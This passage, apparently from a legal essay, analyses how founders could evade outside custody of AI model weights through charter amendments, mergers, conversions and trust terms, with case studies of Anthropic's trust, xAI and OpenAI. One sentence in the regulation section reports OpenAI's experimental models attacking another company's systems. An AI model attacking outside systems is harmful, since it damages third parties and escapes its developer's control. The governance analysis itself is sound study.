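Leaders can also change the number of votes. Many charters let the board issue preferred stock on terms it chooses, which may include extra votes. Founders with 50.1 percent of the votes could reach two-thirds without persuading any existing holder if an ally received new votes equal to about half of all those outstanding. Reaching 85 percent would take new votes equal to about 2.3 times the existing total. Stock exchange rules restrict such tactics at listed companies but don't apply to private ones. To guard against this, the charter can deny newly created classes any vote on the custody article.

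### A share with a veto

The custodians could instead hold their own stock. Section 151 of the Delaware Code lets a charter create classes of stock with special voting powers. The company could issue one share to each custodian, with no dividends and no vote on ordinary business, and require the approval of that class for any change to the custody article. Even founders with 99 percent of the ordinary votes would then need two of the three custodians to approve a change. Governments have used similar "golden shares", most recently at US Steel.

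Section 242 gives a class a separate vote on amendments that adversely change its "powers, preferences, or special rights", but Delaware courts read that phrase narrowly. Stockholders of Fox and Snap argued that amendments protecting officers from some damages claims needed a class vote because they took away the stockholders' power to sue. Chief Justice Seitz (2024) rejected that argument because the power to sue belonged to stockholders generally and was not a special feature of their class. If a custody article is separate from the terms of the custodians' shares, a court could similarly find that repealing it leaves the shares unchanged. The drafters should therefore write the consent right into the terms of the shares.

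The charter should also call the custodians' right over mergers a right to vote. Potter Anderson's *Matulich v. Aegis Communications Group, Inc* concerns preferred stockholders who had a contractual right to "consent" to a merger. Delaware lets a parent company absorb a subsidiary without a stockholder vote if it owns at least 90 percent of every class entitled to vote on a merger. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a right to consent was different from a right to vote, so the parent could go ahead without owning 90 percent of the preferred class. If custodians have a right to vote on mergers, a parent must own 90 percent of their class to merge this way.

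The charter should authorise only three custodian shares, or the board could issue more to its allies. It should also bar the company from buying back or converting the shares, and provide that a departing custodian's shares pass automatically to a successor.

### Mergers that rewrite the charter

A competent corporate lawyer could still get around the draft clause above. It requires a supermajority to amend or repeal the article, but Delaware law treats a merger that has the same effect as a different legal act, so the supermajority requirement would not cover it.

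Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, an act that one section of the corporation statute permits is valid even if another section would have forbidden the same result. In 1936 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a company cancel unpaid dividends owed to preferred stockholders by amending its charter. Four years later it let another company cancel such dividends through a merger.

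In 1989, Chancellor Allen applied the doctrine to protective clauses in *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, a case about Time's acquisition of Warner Communications. Warner's charter required two-thirds of its Series B preferred stockholders to approve any amendment that harmed them. The merger would convert their stock into a new Time preferred stock, and both sides agreed that this would leave the stockholders worse off. Allen held that they had no class vote, because the harm came from the conversion, which was part of a merger.

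A few extra words in the charter changed the result in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey 1998). Avatex created a subsidiary called Xetava on 13 April 1998 and announced the next day that it would merge into it. Xetava would then take the name Avatex, and the preferred stockholders would hold common stock instead. Their consent right covered any harmful amendment or repeal of the charter, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Avatex argued that these words applied only if it survived the merger with an amended charter. Veasey upheld the preferred stockholders' right to vote because no original company survives a consolidation, so Avatex's reading would leave the word "consolidation" without a purpose.

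The words "or otherwise" are not enough by themselves to cover a merger. The Court of Chancery held this in a 1992 case about a charter that restricted changes "by amendment" to the certificate "or otherwise".

Noble (2002), in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, shows how a company can deliberately use a merger to avoid a vote on amending its charter. Juniper, a credit card company, needed $50 million, and its controlling investor would provide it only in exchange for new senior stock. Juniper first considered amending its charter. When it realised that the junior preferred stockholders could block an amendment, it created a shell subsidiary, merged the shell into itself, and rewrote the charter through the merger. The junior holders' stake would fall from about 29 percent to 7 percent, and their claim in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million. The charter gave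 them a vote on some mergers, but not on those with wholly owned subsidiaries. Noble called part of the argument made by Benchmark, a junior holder, "appealing and rational", but refused to stop the merger because the clauses Benchmark relied on did not mention mergers. Business Law Today calls losing a charter vote this way "being 'Benchmarked'".

The rule depends on the wording of the charter, and courts have applied it outside preferred stock, though a judge might feel more sympathy for custodians protecting the public than for the investors in these cases, who were protecting their money. UPS had a charter clause that only a supermajority of all its stock could change. In 1999 it reorganised so that a new company with a different charter became the parent, and the Court of Chancery held that the supermajority rule did not apply. An AI company could do the same and put a new parent above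 the old company. The old company would keep its custody article, but its models would gradually go out of date.

### Leaving Delaware

A company can also escape a Delaware charter by converting into a company of another state under Section 266. Until 2022, a conversion required the approval of every share, including nonvoting shares, which made it useless to any widely held company. A majority of the voting stock is now enough unless the charter requires more.

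The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, used the new rule in 2024. Its charter required a two-thirds vote to amend certain articles, and its chief executive, Jeff Green, controlled about 49 percent of the votes. To move the company to Nevada, Green needed about 35 percent of the other votes if the two-thirds rule applied, and about 2 percent if it did not. A stockholder sued, arguing that the move would replace the protected articles with different ones. Fioravanti (2024), in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, held that a majority was enough. The charter clause covered only amending, repealing or adopting charter provisions, and after *Warner* and *Avatex* its drafters should have known what wording would cover such a move. O'Connell and Lagoumis report that nobody appealed and the company moved to Nevada.

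For companies formed before August 2022, the statute applies any charter restriction on mergers to conversions as well. The charter of a company formed since then must name conversions to restrict them.

The plaintiff could still have argued that the move was unfair, but the Delaware Supreme Court made that harder in *Maffei v. Palkon* in February 2025. TripAdvisor and its parent wanted to move to Nevada, whose law exposes directors and controlling stockholders to fewer lawsuits. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion Out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* (2025) notes that the stockholder vote would have failed without the controlling stockholder's votes. The Court of Chancery had applied the "entire fairness" test, under which the defendants must prove that both the process and the terms were fair. The Supreme Court instead applied the business judgment rule, under which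 judges defer to directors who act loyally, in good faith and on reasonable information.

According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear Day Approval*, the court left an exception under which a move to avoid pending or threatened litigation may still have to pass the stricter test. Leaders who might someday want to end custody therefore have a reason to move the company early, before the custodians have anything to complain about. ArentFox Schiff's *The 'DExit' That Never Happened* finds that the ruling did not cause the mass departure from Delaware that many expected. Even so, the custodians would have a problem if the one company whose weights they hold left.

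Under section 266, a conversion does not affect the company's existing obligations, so a custody contract would still bind the company in Nevada even if the new charter omitted the custody article. A company that is serious about custody should therefore have both a custody contract and a custody article.

### Moving the models instead

The leaders may not need to amend the charter if they can move the weights. Section 271 of Delaware's statute requires a stockholder vote before a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, and courts read "substantially all" literally. In *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc.* (2004), the Delaware Court of Chancery required no stockholder vote for a newspaper group to sell its most valuable business, the Telegraph newspapers in London, because the group would still own a profitable set of newspapers in Chicago. An AI company could similarly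 argue that one model's weights are a small part of a business that also has researchers, chips, customers and other models. A licence to run a copy of the weights may not count as a sale.

Drafters can write a broader rule than section 271. Stream TV's charter, as described in Fioravanti's opinion, gave a class of stockholders a vote on any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all the company's assets or intellectual property. In 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court held that this language covered more than the statute does. A custody article should go further and cover any transfer of the weights, even if they are a small part of the company.

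Transfers within the corporate group are harder to police. A charter binds only the company that adopts it, so a subsidiary with an ordinary charter could train the next model free of custody. The parent's charter can forbid it to let any company it controls train or hold a covered model unless that company has adopted the same article. The draft clause would then need something like this:

> The company shall not use a merger, consolidation, conversion, sale, licence, transfer to an affiliate or any other means to achieve a result that would need consent under this article if achieved directly. No merger or conversion may take effect unless the resulting company's charter contains this article.

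The list matters more than the words "any other means", because courts have put little weight on "or otherwise". The clause might also not cover an action that another part of the charter allows. In a 2012 case that Fioravanti cites, preferred stockholders had a veto that used the *Avatex* wording. The Court of Chancery held that converting their stock under a term already in the charter did not trigger the veto, because the conversion only carried out an existing right.

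The company's charter cannot bind a separate business that the founders own. If they moved researchers and plans to that business, the main restraint would be their duty of loyalty, which forbids directors and officers from taking opportunities that belong to the company.

### How xAI dropped its benefit status

Leaders who control enough votes may not need any of these manoeuvres. Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, committed to a positive effect on society as well as profit. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that under Nevada law an outsider had to assess xAI's compliance every year, and the company had to publish a report. State records show that xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

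Few people noticed for more than a year. According to a summary of CNBC's reporting posted on Dailymotion, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the filings, and xAI had never published an impact report. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in court papers against OpenAI.

Nothing in these reports suggests that xAI broke Nevada law by dropping its benefit status, which restrains a company far less than outside custody would. But a closely held company could remove a custody clause just as quietly. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to give up public benefit status by a simple majority vote, unless its charter says otherwise. A custody article could require the company to notify the custodians of any proposed change and publish it 60 days before the vote. A founder with enough votes could still make the change,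 but the notice would give someone time to go to court.

### Lawful acts that a court can still strike down

Delaware judges ask whether the statute and the company's own documents allow a director's act, and then whether the act is equitable, meaning roughly whether the directors used their power fairly and for a proper purpose. *Gunderson* and *Benchmark* dealt only with the first question.

The equitable test is best known from *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc* (Herrmann, 1971). In October 1971 a group of stockholders prepared to challenge Chris-Craft's management at the annual meeting, which the bylaws set for 11 January 1972. The directors amended the bylaws to move the meeting up to 8 December, as a recent change in the statute allowed, leaving their opponents little time to campaign. The Delaware Supreme Court cancelled the December meeting and restored the January date because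 "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible".

*Hollinger* is closer to weight custody because a controller tried to disable a body that was blocking him. The facts come from the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Black, et al. v. Hollinger, et al* (2005). Conrad Black controlled 72.8 percent of the votes in Hollinger International through a holding company with about 30 percent of its equity. After an investigation into payments to Black and other executives, he agreed in November 2003 to resign as chief executive, repay money and support a sale process run by the board. He then secretly negotiated to sell his own controlling stake to the Barclay brothers.

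On 20 January 2004 the board gave a committee of directors who were not Black's allies broad power to respond. Black used his votes to rewrite the bylaws, dissolving the committee and requiring 80 percent of directors to be present for most business. The new bylaws also required a unanimous vote for major decisions, which gave Black a veto. The committee kept meeting and adopted a defence that made the sale to the Barclays impractical.

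The Court of Chancery ruled on 26 February that Delaware's statute did not forbid the bylaws, but struck them down because Black had adopted them for an inequitable purpose and they had an inequitable effect. The Supreme Court affirmed, so Black could not abolish the committee this way even though he controlled nearly three-quarters of the votes.

Founders who wanted to end custody would try to distinguish their conduct from Black's. He had signed an agreement, broken it almost at once, misled the other directors and taken for himself a deal that belonged to the company. Founders who announced that custody was slowing the company down, disclosed their reasons and won a proper stockholder vote would have done none of this. Stockholders are also generally free to vote in their own interest. The custodians' best evidence would be that leaders made the change secretly, rushed it through before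 a known decision, or aimed it at a custodian who had just refused consent.

The sale of new votes to an ally would face the same test. In *Coster v. UIP*, two stockholders each owned half of a property company and could not agree on its directors. When one of them, Marion Coster, asked the court to appoint someone to break the deadlock, the board sold a one-third stake to a loyal employee. The Court of Chancery found the sale entirely fair. As Faegre Drinker's *An Entirely Fair Transaction Might Still Be Inequitable or Unjustified* (2021) explains, the Supreme Court sent the case back because a fair transaction can still fail the equitable test. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the sale, accepting that the board had acted in good faith to protect the company from a serious threat. Leaders who diluted the opponents of a custody repeal would surely claim the same motive, perhaps by pointing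 to a competitor about to overtake them.

### Void and voidable acts

Delaware courts have generally treated an act that violates the charter as void, so it has no legal effect and the ordinary majority can't rescue it by approving it later. A lawful but inequitable act is only voidable, so ratification or delay can protect it, as delay protected the agreement in *Moelis*. So if the founders repeal the custody article by a valid but unfair vote, the custodians have to challenge it quickly. They are in a stronger position if the company skipped a consent that the charter required.

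Since 2014, sections 204 and 205 of Delaware's statute have let companies ratify, and courts validate, some acts that were void because of faulty authorisation. The custodians would have a good argument against ratification in *Nguyen v. View* (2017), where the Court of Chancery refused to let a company use section 204 to revive a share issue that its majority stockholder had deliberately declined to approve. A custodian's written refusal should have the same effect, so custodians should put every refusal in writing.

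Outsiders who deal with the company also have some protection under Section 124. A transfer is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to make it, although a stockholder can sue to prevent one. Drafters should therefore describe custodian consent as an approval the transaction needs, rather than state outright that the company has no power to transfer its weights. A buyer's lawyers will read the charter before a large deal closes, and many would advise against paying billions of dollars for weights if a court might later declare the sale void.

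## Trusts that hold shares or keys

Founders with enough votes can repeal a charter article, and the company keeps the weights the whole time. To set up a trust, the company has to transfer property, such as stock that elects directors, shares of the decryption key, or the encrypted file. Its leaders could not take that property back just by changing their minds unless the trust document let them, and many trust documents leave somebody that power.

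### The parts of a trust

To create a trust, a *settlor* transfers property to a *trustee*, who becomes the legal owner but must use the property as the trust document directs. For example, a grandmother might transfer shares to a bank for her grandchildren, who are the *beneficiaries*. If the bank spends the dividends on itself, the grandchildren can sue it. A *purpose trust* serves a goal, such as maintaining a grave or protecting a newspaper's independence. It has no beneficiaries to sue the trustee, so the trust document usually names an *enforcer* who can.

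In the running example, the company would be the settlor and a Delaware trust company might be the trustee. The trust's purpose could be to allow use of the weights only under the agreed rules. Choosing the enforcer is harder, because the company is the obvious candidate but also the party the trust is meant to restrain.

A settlor can reserve the right to cancel a trust, but has no such right if the trust is irrevocable, and the trust can then continue even if everyone who made it wants it to end. A later board could vote to take back the key shares, but the company would no longer own them, and the trustee would breach its duties by returning them as a favour. If the trustee went out of business, a court could appoint another. The beneficiaries of a family trust can sometimes agree to end it early and divide the property, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could agree to this.

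Delaware allows a living settlor to change even an "irrevocable" trust with the written consent of the trustees and all the beneficiaries. In a family trust, this option ends when the settlor dies, but a corporate settlor may exist indefinitely, and its current leaders decide what it consents to. How the rule applies to a trust without beneficiaries is less clear. A drafter can make changes harder by giving other outsiders a formal office in the trust, because their consent would then probably be necessary too.

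### Purpose trusts in Delaware

Judges long refused to enforce most purpose trusts. In *Morice v. Bishop of Durham* (1804), an English judge explained, "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance." Courts made an exception for charitable trusts, which a public official could enforce. Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code now permits purpose trusts that are not charitable and allows the trust document to specify who may enforce them. Many other states stop enforcing such trusts after 21 years, but Delaware does not limit how long a trust can hold personal property, which includes company stock and computer equipment.

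A custody trust might qualify as charitable if its only purpose were public safety. The state attorney general could then enforce it, which would solve the problem of finding an enforcer. But a trust that also had to consider the company's profits would probably not qualify, and few boards would give key shares to a trustee who had to ignore profits.

Leaders who can't revoke a trust may still control it through powers the company kept when it signed the trust document. These might let the company approve new trustees, amend "administrative" terms or decide which models the trust covers. The power to remove trustees without giving a reason is the most dangerous, because the company could dismiss one after another until it found one that would release the key. The company doesn't need this power to deal with a dishonest trustee, because a court can remove a trustee for a serious breach of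 trust. As under a custody contract, the key share should stay where it is until the removal case is over.

### Stock, key shares and copies

A trust that holds voting stock acts through the board. If the chief executive orders engineers to copy the weights to a private server, the trustees have to find out, meet and replace enough directors. The new directors then have to meet and overrule the chief executive, and the engineers have to obey the board. If the copying takes an afternoon, the board will act too late. However, unlike a trustee who only holds a key share, trustees who pick directors can influence who becomes chief executive and whether the next model goes into custody.

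A trust that holds key shares can stop the leaders by doing nothing. In the running example, the company needs only one of the three outside shares, so spreading them among three separate trusts gives it three chances to find a weak trustee. If each trustee has a 10 percent chance of giving in, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A single trust holding all three shares would keep the risk at 10 percent, and it could reduce the risk further by requiring three of its five trustees to approve any release. However, one fire or bankruptcy could then lock the company out of its model.

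A trust could also hold the encrypted file, so that leaders who obtained enough key shares would still have nothing to decrypt. This is awkward for a model in daily use, because the file has to be near the chips that run it. The trust could own the machines that store the file and lease them to the company, or it could hold only a backup. A backup would let an investigator check whether somebody had altered the working model, and would preserve a model that the leaders wanted to destroy. But it would not give the trustee a veto, and it would give thieves a second target.

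### Can a trust own model weights?

Every trust needs property. A storage device is ordinary property, and so is the hardware token that contains a key share. It is less obvious who, if anyone, owns the numbers on the device.

American copyright law protects original works by human authors. A training algorithm sets a model's weights, and engineers don't choose the individual values. A developer could argue that its engineers made creative choices about data and design, but those choices may not make them authors of the weights. No American court appears to have settled the question, so a trust that relied only on copyright might own nothing.

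Trade secrecy is a better basis. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which describes a closed model's weights well. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and observed that one "can form the res of a trust", meaning the property the trust holds. But the right lasts only as long as the secret, so the trustee would lose it if the weights leaked and anyone could download them. Trade secrecy also gives the trustee no claim against somebody who independently trains a similar model, and the company would still have the data and code to train another.

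A company could assign the trade secret in its model weights, along with the hardware that stores them, to the trust, which would license the model back for use on approved machines. A chief executive who copied the weights could then be stealing another party's trade secret, which is a federal crime.

Such a transfer would be drastic. Lenders might object, stockholders might claim a right to vote on it, and creditors could later challenge it if the company was nearly insolvent when it gave the asset away. Most boards would be more willing to transfer only key shares.

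Neither kind of transfer covers models that don't exist yet. A trust can hold only existing property, so a declaration that all future weights belong to the trust is at most a promise to transfer them later. A custody trust therefore still depends on a contract to cover new models, which the company must carry out after each training run. Leaders who want to escape the trust could easily start by skipping a transfer and blaming the engineers.

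### Anthropic's trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the best-known trust at a frontier developer, holds stock and picks directors but does not hold weights or keys. Its design is still relevant to custody because Anthropic's lawyers had to decide who could overrule an independent body inside a company that needed billions of dollars from investors.

An early version of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", appeared in the company's investment documents in 2021. Anthropic spent the next two years revising it, partly by asking lawyers to look for ways around it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company created a special Class T stock for the trustees. The stock at first elected one of five directors and would later elect two and then three. The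 trust is a Delaware purpose trust with five voting trustees, and its purpose mirrors the company's mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep disputes in Delaware and under Delaware law.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, which makes it easy to drop a poor trustee, but also means that any three could take control of the trust within a year by declining to renew the other two. The trustees can request information from the company, which may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data.

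The 2023 design allowed major changes to the trust in three ways:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on them;
- the trustees and the directors could agree on them, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board;
- a supermajority of stockholders could make them without the trustees.

Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, because the design would need less correction and more would be at stake.

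The charter that AI Lab Watch obtained in 2024 gave stockholders a second option if they couldn't reach the required share of the general vote, which was 75 percent until November 2025 and 85 percent after that. Until November 2025, the second option required separate majorities of the founders' common stock, the Series A preferred stock from an early funding round, and the other voting preferred stock. After that, it required 75 percent of the founders' stock, half of the Series A and 75 percent of the other preferred. The founders could therefore block the second option, but with enough support from investors they could also use it to avoid the 85 percent requirement.

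Three-quarters of the directors also had to agree. On a board of five that means four, so at least two of the three directors chosen by the trust would have to vote to weaken the trust. This protects the trust well if those directors remain loyal to its aims, but they owe their legal duties to the company, and the trustees cannot order them how to vote.

These rules governed the charter, but the trust agreement was a separate, unpublished document. Shortly before the listing, the pseudonymous writer loops examined the updated charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) and found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Turning the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Loops concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement. This would be a serious gap in a custody arrangement, because whoever can rewrite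 the trust agreement can replace the trustees who vote a special share or change their instructions, even if the charter makes the share itself untouchable.

According to Morley and colleagues, the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. They could sue trustees who abused their position, but neither has much reason to sue trustees who are too timid. The public, whose interests the trust is supposed to protect, is not among those who could enforce it. A custody trust should name at least one enforcer with no financial interest in the company, such as a university or another custodian.

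### The trust in practice

The trust used its powers slowly. AI Lab Watch understood that the trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic announced the choice, software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. The charter entitled the trust to elect three of five directors from November 2024. The trust's choices became a majority of the board only in April 2026, according to a company announcement quoted by Kingston, a business ethics professor. Anthropic had publicly promised a majority within four years, so this was still ahead of the deadline.

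That majority soon lapsed. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops reported in October that the seat was still empty. The board had seven seats by then, with three filled by the trust's choices and three by other directors. Under the charter, the chief executive could normally break a tie. The trust was legally entitled to a majority but lacked one for months because it had not filled a vacancy. Custodians with key shares need a stricter rule that counts an empty seat as a refusal.

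The trustees have changed too. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained in October 2026. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist; one seat was vacant (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left that seat in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

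When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors and noted that they hold no equity. There is no sign that Cuéllar acted improperly. But a trustee who may later want a senior job at the company has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it, even without owning stock. A custody trust could bar its trustees from working for the company for several years after they leave the trust.

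### The 2026 listing

Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares, and trading began on 19 November (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). Four days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. The terms then became public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the filing.

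The listing gave the company five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote, divided among all Class A shares | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
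| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, and the founders' Class F share carries enough votes to choose them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock can't dilute that share. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

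The founders' actual voting power exceeds 50.1 percent. Lichtenberg reports that they also own about 240 million Class A shares each. According to Rijo, two charities have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable authority to vote their stock.

The trust's control of the board is also limited. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own, one short of a majority. The trustees must also notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This notice gives the leadership time to lobby against a candidate, but not the power to veto one.

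None of these powers gives the trustees direct control of the weights. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The charter examined by loops in October came closest to a custody right, because it entitled the trust to notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model. That notice only allows the trustees to try to block a transfer through the directors they elect, although the Bilanz article describes the trust as able to block important decisions. AI Lab Watch found that the 2024 charter gave the trustees five calendar days' notice of a sale or transfer of stock carrying half the votes.

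### Who can override the trust now

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes changes to the structure as very difficult because several parties have to agree. Both can be right, since thousands of employees may be hard to persuade. The 75 and 85 percent thresholds come from the private company's charter, which counted classes of preferred stock, and they may no longer apply. Anyone relying on the trust would need to take the exact thresholds from exhibit 99.1 and the charter that took effect at the listing.

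Morley and colleagues presented the failsafe in 2023 as a protection for stockholders against the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can now use it include the chief executive and the president, who belong to the leadership that the trust is supposed to check. They would need the support of a workforce that they manage.

Employees could still be an obstacle. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its stated mission, and the leaders would have to explain to them why the trust should be removed. But in the best-known employee intervention at an AI company, the employees backed the leader against the board. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Employees who own stock also stand to gain if a restraint on sales disappears.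 Anthropic's employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, Rijo reports, so those who leave for a rival in protest can't vote on later decisions.

The same terms would work badly for a custody trust. If trustees held the three outside key shares in the running example, and founders and employees could jointly rewrite the trust agreement, the leaders could get the key by persuading their own staff to support a rewrite. But they would have to campaign openly, which would give the trustees some warning.

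### Should anyone be able to remove the guardians?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, made the main case against the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, before the charter or the trust agreement was public. He argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. In his view, opposing people with enormous financial incentives is hard, and a trust agreement could easily leave the trustees without practical power even if its drafters meant well.

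The evidence since then partly answers the charge. The trust has elected several directors, and its choices did reach a majority of the board, so it has some power. Requiring a large supermajority to override the trust also protects much of that power, just as a president's veto stands when Congress can't muster two-thirds against it. But there is no publicly known case of the trust stopping something that Anthropic's leaders wanted, so nobody knows whether they would respect its decision or try to use the override.

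According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter, who drew on the long fight over Ben & Jerry's independent board, consider Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust. Trustees can make mistakes, and if they choose their own successors, those mistakes may persist for decades. They could block a useful medical model out of excessive caution, or pursue a political cause unrelated to safety. Investors who fear this will pay less for the stock, and leaders who can't lawfully remove a guardian have more reason to look for an unlawful or underhand way to do it.

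The argument is persuasive about investors, but it does not apply easily to Anthropic after the listing, because it depends on the people who can remove the guardian having somewhat different interests from the leaders. Public stockholders now have less than half of the general vote, and Mowshowitz reads the override as belonging to founders and employees. A guardian whom the leaders can help remove is in a weaker position than one whom only outside investors can remove, even if the required percentage is the same.

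Outside investors would not be ideal either, because they also profit when a company releases a model sooner. A custody trust could let them replace the trustees but not change the trust's purpose or unlock the key. For example, holders of three-quarters of the stock not owned by founders or employees might be able to dismiss a trustee. An independent body would then choose the successor, and every key share would stay locked for 90 days. Investors could thus remove an incompetent trustee without giving anyone quick access to the weights. This would not satisfy investors who object to the trust's purpose, who would have to decide whether to accept it before buying the stock.

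Even with a good removal rule, a trust still depends heavily on who its trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. A custody trust also depends on its trustees' character, but their job is simpler because they only have to decide whether a request meets written rules, while Anthropic's trustees have to judge who would make a good director.

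### Who pays the trustees

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, shows how a trust can depend on its settlor for money. Meta, then called Facebook, set up a trust in October 2019 to pay for the board and keep it at arm's length. The trustees have some independence in running the trust. The Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) shows the six individual trustees amending the trust agreement themselves.

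But the trust had no income of its own. Facebook committed $130 million in 2019 and expected the money to last about six years. Meta announced another $150 million in July 2022, less than three years later. A company that dislikes a trust's decision can't take back money it has irrevocably paid in, but it can decline to make the next payment. Trustees who know that the money will run out in two years may become more careful about whom they offend, even if the company never threatens them.

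A custody contract can prepay its fees for a fixed term, but a trust with no end date needs an endowment. Suppose guarding the key shares, inspecting the hardware and keeping lawyers ready cost $5 million a year. If the trust could safely spend 4 percent of its capital annually, it would need $125 million. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November 2026, according to Zinner, so the endowment would be roughly 0.1 percent of that. The company should pay in cash or government bonds. If it paid in its own stock, the trustees would lose part of their budget whenever a refusal to release a model pushed down the share price.

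## Regulation and agreements with public authorities

Contracts, charters and trusts all start from documents that the company signs, and its leaders usually keep some role in changing them. They have no such role in changing a statute. If a law required outside custody of model weights, a board resolution to end the arrangement would have no legal effect.

Breaking a public rule can also have worse consequences than breaking a contract. The company may be fined or lose a licence it needs, and its executives may face prosecution. An official can act without waiting for a custodian to complain. After OpenAI's experimental models attacked another company's systems in July 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative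 Subpoena* (2026).

A law can bind the custodians too. In the running example, the company needs only one of the three outside key shares, and a custodian who gives in risks little more than a lawsuit. A statute could make it a crime to hand over a share without the required consents, which would give a frightened custodian a good reason to refuse.

Competition is another argument for a general rule. Fried and Reiter doubt that many companies will install strong guardians voluntarily, and they expect unguarded companies to take any profitable projects that guarded ones give up. A developer that was the only one to accept outside custody would likewise risk losing projects to its competitors.

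Since no frontier developer is under such a rule, the nearest case is a pair of agreements that two states negotiated with OpenAI.

### Why two states could bargain with OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also has authority because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there.

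In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit with a large stake in the business but no control over it. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. The business instead became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 both attorneys general conditionally agreed not to object. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had spent more than a year on the review. Her financial adviser was Moelis & Company, a bank whose own stockholder agreement was then before the Delaware Supreme Court.

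The states had this leverage only because OpenAI started as a charity. Anthropic and xAI started as companies, so no attorney general could demand similar terms from them in return for approving a restructuring.

### The Foundation's directors and its safety committee

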